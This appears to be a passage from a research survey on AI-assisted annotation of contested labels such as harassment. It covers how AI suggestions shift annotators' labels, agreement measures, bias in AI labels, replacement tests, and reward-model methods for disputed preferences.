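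Annotators see no AI output before step 3, so the platform gets ten independent first labels for each post and keeps them as its record of what people think. A later label replaces an annotator's first one only if the annotator misread something or has since learned a new fact. If the annotator now weighs the considerations differently, the platform keeps both labels and records what the annotator saw in between.

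If a first label takes 30 seconds and a second look 45, steps 2 and 3 take about 208 hours of annotators' time. Collecting five unaided labels per post would take about 42. The team could instead use the full protocol for 200 randomly chosen posts and collect five unaided labels for each of the other 800, which would take about 75 hours, not counting steps 4 and 5. If the lists of evidence mostly lead annotators to correct misreadings, the team can extend them to the other posts. The team should repeat the comparison as annotators gain experience, since the DeepMind annotators eventually did just as well without the evidence.

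## Measuring what the assistance did without an answer key

When its 100 annotators have finished, the platform will have labels for the same posts from people with and without AI help, but still no answer key. Teams in this position usually check how often annotators agree and how well an AI scores against the finished labels. Both figures can improve just because annotators copied the AI.

### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

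A model scored on labels it influenced is partly scored against its own suggestions. In the New York experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The increase tended to be largest where the model and unassisted annotators had differed most. For the theme "trust, rapport and relationships", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while for "discussion of post-pandemic future" it stayed at 0.81.

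Some of the increase could reflect better labels, since GPT-4 may have spotted themes that unassisted annotators missed. This can't be determined from the score alone, because copying a mistake from GPT-4 raises it as much as copying a correct label. A partial check is to score a second model whose output no annotator saw. If the suggestions mostly corrected annotators' mistakes, the second model's score should rise too, though it could also rise because the two models interpret the concept in the same way.

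The same circularity can arise even when no annotator sees suggestions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a benchmark of contract clauses in which people labelled 15 of the 54 parts. A model labelled the other 39 after its developers tuned it until its scores were, on average, within 0.3 of human scores. The paper discloses that most of its results therefore measure agreement with a model. A dataset whose annotators saw suggestions needs a similar note so that readers can discount the scores.

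### A simple model of uptake

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows why agreement is a poor guide. Suppose an annotator adopts the AI's suggestion with probability λ (lambda) and otherwise judges alone. If *p* is the chance that they would label a post "harassment" unaided, then the chance after the AI suggests "harassment" is

(1 − λ)*p* + λ

With *p* = 0.4 and λ = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. Two annotators agree if both choose "harassment" or neither does, so if each chooses it at a rate of *r*, they agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)².

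| | No suggestion | "Harassment" suggested, λ = 0.3 | "Harassment" suggested, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator chooses "harassment" | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| At least three of five choose it | 32% | 65% | 84% |
| Two annotators agree | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

With λ = 0.3, the chance that the dataset records the post as harassment doubles, but agreement barely changes. The suggestion goes against the larger group, so as λ increases from zero, it first divides annotators more evenly. Agreement rises above its original level only when λ is more than a third. A team that relied on rising agreement as a warning sign would miss this change in its labels.

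Kappa can also be misleading because it can rise even when the suggestions contain no information about the posts. Suppose every post has *p* = 0.4. Unaided annotators agree only as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 0. If a coin toss determines the suggestion for each post, and everyone who labels that post sees the same one, kappa rises to 0.09 with λ = 0.3 and to 0.25 with λ = 0.5.

One remedy is to measure agreement separately for posts with the same suggestion. In the coin-toss example, kappa within each set is 0 again. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to find online workers who secretly copy an AI's answers. The method groups questions by the AI's label. A worker gains credit for agreeing with a colleague on a question, and loses credit if the colleague gave the same answer to a different question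 with the same AI label. Gains and losses roughly cancel out for someone who only copies the AI.

The method was tested on real datasets in which simulated cheats replaced some of the workers. For labels of hateful comments, it ranked a real worker above a cheat about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for plain agreement. This was only a small gain over an older method that ignores the AI's labels, which reached 84 per cent. For preferences between chatbot answers, the new method scored 85 per cent and the best alternatives scored 70. It gives credit for what workers have in common beyond the AI's label, so someone with a sincere but rare view would score badly. A low score alone is therefore not a good reason to remove someone from a project on a contested concept.

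Secret copying can also distort the unassisted baseline. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which up to 40 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task. If supposedly unassisted annotators do this, their labels already reflect the AI's influence, and the measured uptake will be too low.

### Randomising the suggestion

A team can estimate λ by randomly choosing which suggestion each annotator sees. In the example, 58 per cent of annotators choose "harassment" when that is the suggestion. When the suggestion is "not harassment", only (1 − λ)*p*, or 28 per cent, do. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

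[(1 − λ)*p* + λ] − (1 − λ)*p* = λ

Since *p* cancels out, the team doesn't need to know the right label or have an unassisted group. With 500 labels for each suggestion, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and it is larger if a few annotators supply many of the labels.

This assumes that annotators are equally likely to adopt either suggestion, whatever their own view and however plausible the suggestion is. It also assumes that when they don't adopt a suggestion, they judge as they would have without the AI, and that earlier suggestions haven't changed how they read the post. Real annotators probably violate some of these assumptions, since most people would find it easier to reject an absurd suggestion than a reasonable one.

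An unassisted group makes it possible to check whether the two suggestions have the same λ. Suppose 40 per cent of that group choose "harassment", compared with 58 per cent of annotators shown the suggestion "harassment" and 36 per cent of those shown "not harassment". The first suggestion changed the answers of 18 in every 60 annotators who would otherwise have disagreed with it, so its λ is 0.3. The second changed the answers of 4 in every 40, so its λ is 0.1. The 22-point difference between the assisted groups is still a valid estimate of the average effect of showing one suggestion instead of the other, but it is no longer the share of annotators who copied.

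A random suggestion will sometimes be one that no competent model would make. Choosing at random between labels that the AI produced under two rival definitions avoids this. The labels from this test should stay out of the final dataset.

The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect appeared to be stronger under time pressure. A team can therefore measure the AI's influence precisely without learning whether it was beneficial.

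### Five measures and what they detect

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Share of labels that match the AI's, with help minus without | Movement towards the AI | Whether the movement corrected mistakes |
| Effect of random suggestions | Share choosing a label when the AI suggests it, minus the share when it suggests the other | Influence that doesn't depend on the suggestion being right | Why people followed it |
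| Distance between distributions | For each post, half the sum of the differences between the two groups' label shares, ignoring signs | Movement in any direction | Which direction the labels moved |
| Minority survival | A minority label's share with help, divided by its share without | Loss of dissent | Whether the dissent was a mistake |
| Later endorsement | Share of changed labels that annotators repeat weeks later, with no AI output in view | Changes that depended on seeing the suggestion | Lasting influence from the AI |

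The distance measure compares soft labels. If 60 per cent of unassisted annotators and 90 per cent of assisted ones call a post harassment, the distance is 0.3. If the AI raises the share choosing "harassment" for some posts and lowers it for others, the average across the collection can stay the same, but the distances for individual posts will show the change. Small groups also differ a lot by chance. If 40 per cent of all suitable annotators would choose "harassment", two groups of five will differ by 24 points on average even without any AI. To account for this, the team can randomly shuffle the annotators between the two groups many times, keeping their labels, and check whether the real distance is larger than the shuffled distances usually are.

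Minority survival matters most when the majority label doesn't show the loss of minority views. Suppose one in five annotators would call a type of post harassment, and the AI suggests "not harassment". If five annotators label each post without the suggestion, at least one records the minority view on 67 per cent of posts. With the suggestion, this falls to 53 per cent at λ = 0.3 and 41 per cent at λ = 0.5. The majority label is nearly always "not harassment" in all three cases, so a team that kept only majority labels would see almost no change.

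The team should use one set of unassisted labels to identify the minority view on each post and a separate set to measure its share. Otherwise the team will select some posts on which one person happened to dissent, and dissent on those posts would probably fall in any new group, assisted or not. Looking at who stopped dissenting also helps. If they are mostly people who said beforehand that politicians must put up with protesters, the AI has probably suppressed a position. If they are scattered across the group and report having misread the post, the changes look more like corrections.

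To interpret later endorsement, the team needs to know how often people would change their labels anyway. Annotators in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment gave a different label about a quarter of the time after two weeks. Labels that people have already changed once are probably even less stable, because people tend to change their minds about posts they find difficult. The fairest comparison is with labels that annotators without AI help changed on a second look. If people later abandon 45 per cent of the revisions they made after AI help and 30 per cent of those they made without it, some of the AI's influence was temporary.

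Standing by a label when asked again is better evidence of a considered judgement than choosing it while looking at the AI's suggestion. It isn't proof, since Vicente and Matute's participants kept repeating the AI's errors after its help had stopped. The team could also show annotators the best argument for the other label before asking them again. Someone who keeps their label after reading that argument has at least considered more than the AI's side.

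### When good agreement hides a wrong conclusion

Teams usually collect labels to answer a question, such as whether abuse is increasing. Even labels that are nearly all correct can lead to the wrong answer if the errors are concentrated in one part of the data.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulate 10,000 medical records in which a new drug makes an adverse reaction more likely. The true effect in their statistical model is 1.0. Three imaginary AI annotators mark which records mention a reaction.

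| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly reactions missed among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly reactions missed among patients on the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. Its random errors blur the difference between the drugs, while the other two annotators' errors distort it. The second annotator's errors make the new drug look much safer than it is.

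Yang and Wang also had eight language models score children's essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the original human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The estimate closest to 0.44 came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, although another model had the highest correlation, at 0.73.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how common such distortions are. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the AI's labels produced a statistically significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human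 labels showed, or reversed its direction. Conclusions were wrong about 31 per cent of the time with the best models and 50 per cent with the smallest, compared with about 62 per cent if they had been chosen at random.

More accurate models generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues could find a combination of model and prompt that produced a false positive. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only one can therefore reach almost any conclusion, intentionally or not.

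Many of the wrong conclusions behind these figures came from results near the usual threshold for significance, where a small change in the labels is enough to change the conclusion. The models are also old; GPT-4o was among the best. More importantly for contested concepts, the researchers removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, which left an average alpha of 0.91. The study therefore measures how AI labels distort conclusions when people mostly agree on the answer.

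### The word "you" and a false trend

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, traced a distortion of this kind to its cause. They used 1.25 million comments on news articles, each of which several people had labelled for toxicity, and asked whether toxicity increases as people reply to replies. It falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the human majority labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5.

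Haiku tends to label comments toxic when they address someone. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most people considered harmless, it flagged 12 per cent of those without a word such as "you" or "your" and 51 per cent of those with four or more. A single human annotator, compared with the majority of the others, flagged 6 and 10 per cent. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku flags more of them. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample, two thirds of the distortion disappeared.

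Haiku's bias is hard to explain entirely by disagreement over whether confrontational address is toxic, or by hostility that the human annotators missed. The bias was also strong in comments that no annotator had found toxic. Annotators who saw the comment being answered, and so knew whom "you" referred to, did not report a rise in toxicity either. Recommending an awesome article, for example, is hard to call toxic under any definition.

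Kappa can't reveal this bias because it depends only on how many comments each labeller flags and how many they both flag, not on where in the conversation they disagree. Yue and Vance prove that labels from an AI with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could, in principle, produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Across the AI systems they tested, higher kappa usually went with less distortion. However, the two Claude models had the highest kappa of seven language models when all seven flagged equally many comments, and they distorted this trend the most.

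A more direct check is to look for the trend where it shouldn't exist, such as among comments that people considered harmless. The share of these comments that Haiku flagged rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human annotator. A team can run the same check on assisted labels by testing whether disagreements with the unassisted majority depend on something relevant to the team's question, such as the writer's dialect or party.

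These studies used AI labels directly, but annotators who adopt an AI's labels also adopt its pattern of errors. In the λ model, the trend in assisted labels is (1 − λ) times the human trend plus λ times the AI's. If annotators adopted Haiku's labels 30 per cent of the time and otherwise labelled as the crowd did, the trend would be 0.7 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × 0.93, a rise of about 0.2 points per level. The crowd's downward trend would turn upward if annotators adopted Haiku's labels just over 11 per cent of the time.

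### Auditing the conclusion

A team can correct such a distortion with a random sample of human labels. Suppose an AI labels 31 per cent of 10,000 posts as harassment. In a random sample of 1,000 of those posts, the AI labels 30 per cent as harassment and unaided annotators label 22 per cent. The AI's rate is 8 points too high by the annotators' standard, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 23 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the AI is, provided that the sample is random and the annotators haven't seen the AI's output.

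Yue and Vance choose comments for human review with known but unequal probabilities, favouring those that affect the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict. In simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Correcting only for Haiku's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points per level, because that method assumes errors are equally likely everywhere.

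Baumann and colleagues found that two similar correction methods greatly reduced false positives but made researchers miss many more real differences. A random sample of human labels alone often worked better. With 100 human labels, the rate of false positives was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers combined human and AI labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, about 20 per cent of all conclusions were still wrong.

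For a contested concept, the audit shows what a particular group of people would conclude under a particular rule for combining their votes. In the news comments, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when a majority of annotators decided what counted as toxic, but only 1.63 times as likely when one randomly chosen annotator did. Neither figure is the true one, so a team should decide which question it wants to answer before buying labels, and report whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable rule.

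### What replacement tests show when people disagree

Some researchers propose statistical tests of whether an AI can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares an AI with each of at least three annotators on 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and counts how often the AI matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted one does. It also allows for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed.

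An AI can pass the test by always siding with the majority. Suppose six of ten annotators, including Ana, call every post of a certain kind harassment, and the other four, including Ben, never do. The AI always calls these posts harassment. Without Ben, nine annotators remain, and the AI agrees with six of them while Ben agrees with three. Without Ana, the AI and Ana each agree with five of the remaining nine. The AI beats all four dissenters and ties with everyone else, so it passes easily if the test makes any allowance for cost. If it then replaced all ten annotators, the data would no longer include the view held by 40 per cent of them.

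The test uses the annotators' collective answers in place of an answer key, which is sensible if their differences are mostly noise. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) works even when different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than an acceptable margin. The default margin is a 10 per cent increase in disagreement. If human alpha is 0.20, for example, disagreement may rise from 0.80 to 0.88, which lowers alpha to 0.12. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35 per cent passed with a standard prompt and 47 per cent with the best prompt for each.

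Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators who held different views. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. An AI that labelled at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, because the annotators agreed so little that random labels barely reduced agreement. The researchers therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that it can't detect errors that the AI shares with people.

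They propose two variants for projects in which disagreement matters. The first requires the AI to pass within each group of annotators. On the chatbot safety dataset DICES-350, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but three of them failed among Latinx annotators. This variant can only find differences between groups that the team thought to record. The second fails an AI that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it. This is useful because replacing a human label with the AI's increased agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt. The increase may mean that the AI was less noisy than a person or that it displaced a minority view.

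Comparing models by how often they match a single human answer has similar problems. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items with several acceptable ratings. Common validation methods selected an AI judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for this. Baumann and colleagues found that models could pass Calderon and colleagues' replacement test and still lead a study to wrong conclusions.

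Both replacement tests need labels from people who haven't seen the AI's output. In the λ example, an AI that suggests "harassment" matches 40 per cent of unaided labels and 58 per cent of assisted ones. An AI could therefore fail a test against annotators who label independently, but pass it against the same annotators after they have worked with it for a while.

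## Training models on disputed labels

A user asks a chatbot to write a post urging people to shout at the housing minister whenever she eats out. The chatbot declines in answer A and writes the post in answer B. Developers show both answers to the ten annotators who judged the earlier post about the minister without AI help. The six who called that post harassment, including Ana, prefer A, while the other four, including Ben, prefer B. The developers must turn this split into a training signal.

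### How a 60 to 40 split becomes a near-certainty

Developers usually train a reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the probability that an annotator prefers A is a logistic function of *d*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. With six votes for A and four for B, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which gives a probability of 0.6.

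The fitted difference would be 0.41 whether Ana's side always chose A and Ben's side always chose B, or all ten annotators slightly preferred A, each choosing it 60 per cent of the time. A soft label of 0.6 can't distinguish these cases either.

The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), perfect training would make the probability of each answer proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β (beta) is the strength of the optimisation. If A and B were equally likely at first, the odds of A over B become 1.5^β.

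| Strength of optimisation (β) | Odds of A over B | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 20 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

At a strength of 10, the chatbot refuses nearly every time, although four in ten annotators wanted it to help. Before training the reward model, many developers also replace the votes with the majority's choice, as HateXplain did with its labels.

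Strong optimisation also magnifies any shift in annotators' choices caused by AI help. In the earlier example, annotators adopted a suggestion 30 per cent of the time, which raised the share choosing one label from 40 to 58 per cent. If a suggestion made the same change to the share preferring A, a chatbot trained at a strength of 10 would give A 96 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

### Adding a third answer

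Suppose the developers add answer C, which offers to write a post calling for a protest outside the ministry. The table shows how satisfied each side would be with each answer, on an imaginary scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often annotators prefer an answer when it is compared with each of the other two, averaged over the two comparisons.

| Answer | Ana's six | Ben's four | Average of all ten | Less satisfied side | Preferred to another answer |
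|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 | 60% |
| B: writes the post | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 1 | 20% |
| C: offers another protest | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 | 70% |

The last column is the Borda score. In their survey of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda score if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately. So C would come first, although six of the ten annotators prefer A to C. If the developers train on majority choices instead, A comes first because most annotators prefer it to each of the other two answers. A also has the highest average satisfaction, while C is best for the less satisfied side.

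The ranking can change even if nobody's preferences change. Developers usually get candidate answers from a language model, which may produce the same answer in several wordings. With four wordings of the refusal in the comparison set, each wording has a Borda score of 54 per cent and C's score falls to 52 per cent, so the refusal now comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. To use it, someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

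### Giving each side its own reward model

Developers can use a small set of reward models instead of a single one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one answer matches the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, for example, one model that prefers A, with a weight of 0.6, and one that prefers B, with a weight of 0.4, would be enough for that pair. Developers could train a chatbot on each reward model, then either show users answers from several chatbots, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

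The researchers trained one model to match the vote shares, then trained each later model on the remaining error, adjusting all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched held-out votes better than any single model could if it were counted as fully preferring one answer. Such a model has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60 to 40 split.

That standard is fairly easy to beat, because a Bradley–Terry model that gives A a probability of 0.6 matches the same votes exactly. The advantage of the set should appear when developers optimise chatbots strongly, since a single score then favours one answer almost every time. In the experiment, each reward model ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed between models, but no chatbots were trained. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models in place of human votes.

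The method works without records of which annotator cast which vote, but people's actual viewpoints can't be recovered without them. Suppose six of the ten also prefer a cautious answer to a medical question. These could be the same six who prefer the refusal, or the two groups could share as few as two people. Both cases give the same vote shares, so one of the reward models may combine opinions that no annotator holds together. The researchers say that calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, although a supposedly neutral answer can also be biased.

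### Learning how divisive an answer is

A variance-aware reward model gives each answer an average score and a spread. A wide spread should mean that people's opinions of the answer vary a lot. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

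Two extra labels per answer, called anchors, solve this problem. They record whether the answer is above a low bar and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of clearing the low bar and a 16 per cent chance of clearing the high one, its average is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 per cent, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2. The second answer is more likely to be judged very good and also more likely to be judged bad.

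The evidence for better predictions is mixed. In one test, Fang and colleagues trained models on the MultiPref dataset, with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy rose from 71.7 per cent with Bradley–Terry to 80.4 on the benchmark RewardBench, but fell from 59.3 to 58.2 on another, PPE-P. They also found that choosing answers by their score minus a deduction for spread gave better results, as judged by another reward model.

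The anchors came from AI models, which is a serious weakness for contested concepts because the spread partly reflects how an AI scores answers rather than how far people disagree. The method also assumes that opinions of an answer follow a bell curve, which has one peak, so it can only represent two opposed camps, such as Ana's and Ben's, as a wide range of opinion. Deducting for spread steers the chatbot away from divisive answers, which may be prudent but doesn't represent either camp.

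### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can also train a reward model for each group of annotators, then train the chatbot to give the least satisfied group the best result it can. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, works this way. In the table above, this rule selects C because neither side's satisfaction with it falls below 5.

The result depends on which groups the developers recognise. Suppose they add a group that makes up 1 per cent of annotators and scores A at 3 and the other two answers at 1. The rule now selects A for everyone, but C would have won if the developers had folded these people into a larger group. Halpern and colleagues add in their paper on calibrated rewards that fixed groups often lack enough data.

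The rule also needs information about how strongly people feel. One comparison per annotator can't provide this, because an even split looks the same whether everyone is indifferent or half the annotators strongly oppose the other half. According to the social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough under certain mathematical conditions, and the time people take to choose may also carry information. But even good estimates of intensity don't show that a score of 5 means the same thing to Ana and Ben.

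### When annotators have no settled preference

All of these methods assume that annotators' choices express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this first. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model based on human judgements.) They distinguish four kinds of response:

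| Response | What is behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The task confused the annotator, or the annotator didn't read carefully | Fix the task or screen annotators |
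| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it, and preserve differences |

One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most annotators lack opinions.

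In a second dataset, on harmful requests, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. But someone who scores nearly every harmful request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may partly explain the link. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could favour strict ones, whether or not their views are more genuine. The researchers say they don't yet know whether such filtering improves reward models.

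Defenders of the standard method can reply that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that it is reasonable to train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where the annotator weighs real considerations differently each time. They object to treating these preferences the same way as random clicks or responses to irrelevant wording.

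Consistency tests also can't detect when annotators understand a concept differently. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

If people construct a preference from whatever stands out, an AI's explanation can influence that preference during co-annotation by drawing attention to some considerations over others. An undecided annotator might prefer the refusal after reading an explanation about the minister's private life, but prefer B after reading one about the right to protest. This is an inference from research on human judgement, which doesn't establish how often AI explanations have this effect.

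The reward model is usually trained on the user's request and the two answers, but not on the explanation that the annotator read, so it learns to link the annotator's choice to features of the answers. If a different explanation would have reversed the choice, the model has learned a preference that depended on something missing from its training data, and the annotator can't correct this. If developers have recorded which choices were assisted, they can compare reward models trained with and without those choices.

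### When models learn from labels that models suggested

A model suggests labels, annotators adopt some of them, and developers train the next model on the result. If that model then suggests labels for the next dataset, its errors and how it applies the concept could become more entrenched with each round. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but the evidence for the loop as a whole is weaker.

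The New York annotators' labels moved sharply towards the suggestions they saw, so the first step is well supported. Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias through two more steps in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

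A new group of people then did the task, first alone and later with the classifier's answer shown after each of their own. Alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the classifier, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent in the last block. They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same faces, so they had absorbed its bias. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

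The classifier's training data may help explain why it exaggerated the bias. A version trained on almost perfect labels with a three-point bias also had a three-point bias, while a version trained on random labels with the same bias output "more sad" every time. When the faces don't help predict the labels, a model is most accurate if it always chooses the more common label. Disputed labels could have a similar effect, because a model that can't predict who will disagree can do little better than choose the majority label.

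In the experiment just described, nobody trained a second classifier on labels from the people the first had influenced. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated repeated retraining, but their models added labels directly to the data. Their simplest example has images that could show either a nurse or a doctor, with twice as many labelled "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely label marks every new image "nurse", so the imbalance grows when its labels enter the next dataset. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time keeps the proportions stable.

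They also proved a limit on how much bias can build up. If each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels, and training never adds more than δ to the bias in its data, the total increase is at most δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. With δ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points for equal numbers of human and model labels, and 20 points for nine model labels to every human one.

The proof assumes that new human labels are free of the model's influence. Labels from people who saw the model's suggestions don't meet this condition, so a team that counts them as human labels will overestimate its protection.

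Annotators' adoption of a model's suggestions need not by itself cause a snowball effect. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators would call a kind of post harassment, the model always suggests "harassment", and annotators adopt the suggestion 30 per cent of the time. The share labelling it harassment rises to 72 per cent in the first round and stays there in the second if nothing else changes. To keep rising, it needs some other change, such as a shift in annotators' unaided judgements. The unaided judgements of Glickman and Sharot's participants did shift. If a tenth of the gap between unaided and assisted labels carried over into annotators' own judgement each round, the share who would not call the post harassment without help would fall from 40 to just under 30 per cent after ten rounds.

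*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more broadly that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. It cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased AI's racial preferences and resisted only when the bias was extreme. These experiments support the step from model to person, but the paper infers the compounding from separate steps. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) more cautiously presents a feedback loop between models and people as a hypothesis, with a mathematical model and what it describes as the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. It studies how chatbots affect beliefs, which is related to annotation but not the same.

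Some annotation projects do measure successive rounds, but for tasks with clearer answers. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin over nine rounds, and the program learned from the corrections. The share of words that needed correcting levelled off after the fourth round, at about the same time as the program's accuracy on separate test data. In *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), annotators had to correct fewer of a model's image labels as retraining went on, and the model got better at detecting objects.

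If annotators correct a model's labels for a contested concept less often over time, the model may have learned what they think, or they may have learned to accept its suggestions. None of these studies follows a contested label through several rounds of suggestion, adoption and retraining, so this feedback loop is a plausible risk of unknown size. To monitor it, a team can have new annotators label the same posts without AI help in every round, and compare their labels and the latest model's with those from the first round. If the model's labels change but the new annotators' don't, the model is drifting away from the people it is supposed to learn from. If the project's regular annotators also drift when they label without help, they have probably absorbed some of the model's judgements.

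### Every view, a compromise or one rule

A training method also determines what happens to people on the losing side of a dispute. Researchers can use social choice theory to show which rule a method applies and what follows from it, but choosing the rule is a moral and political decision, even when the method has a strong mathematical guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning, which gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction when each annotator makes one comparison. In the example with three answers, it would choose A every time, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

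One position is that a system should represent every reasonable view. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of this position with the question of when Malaysia became independent. People may reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79 per cent of prompts, a majority found at least two answers acceptable, so a system that kept only one would discard an answer that most of the judges for that prompt accepted.

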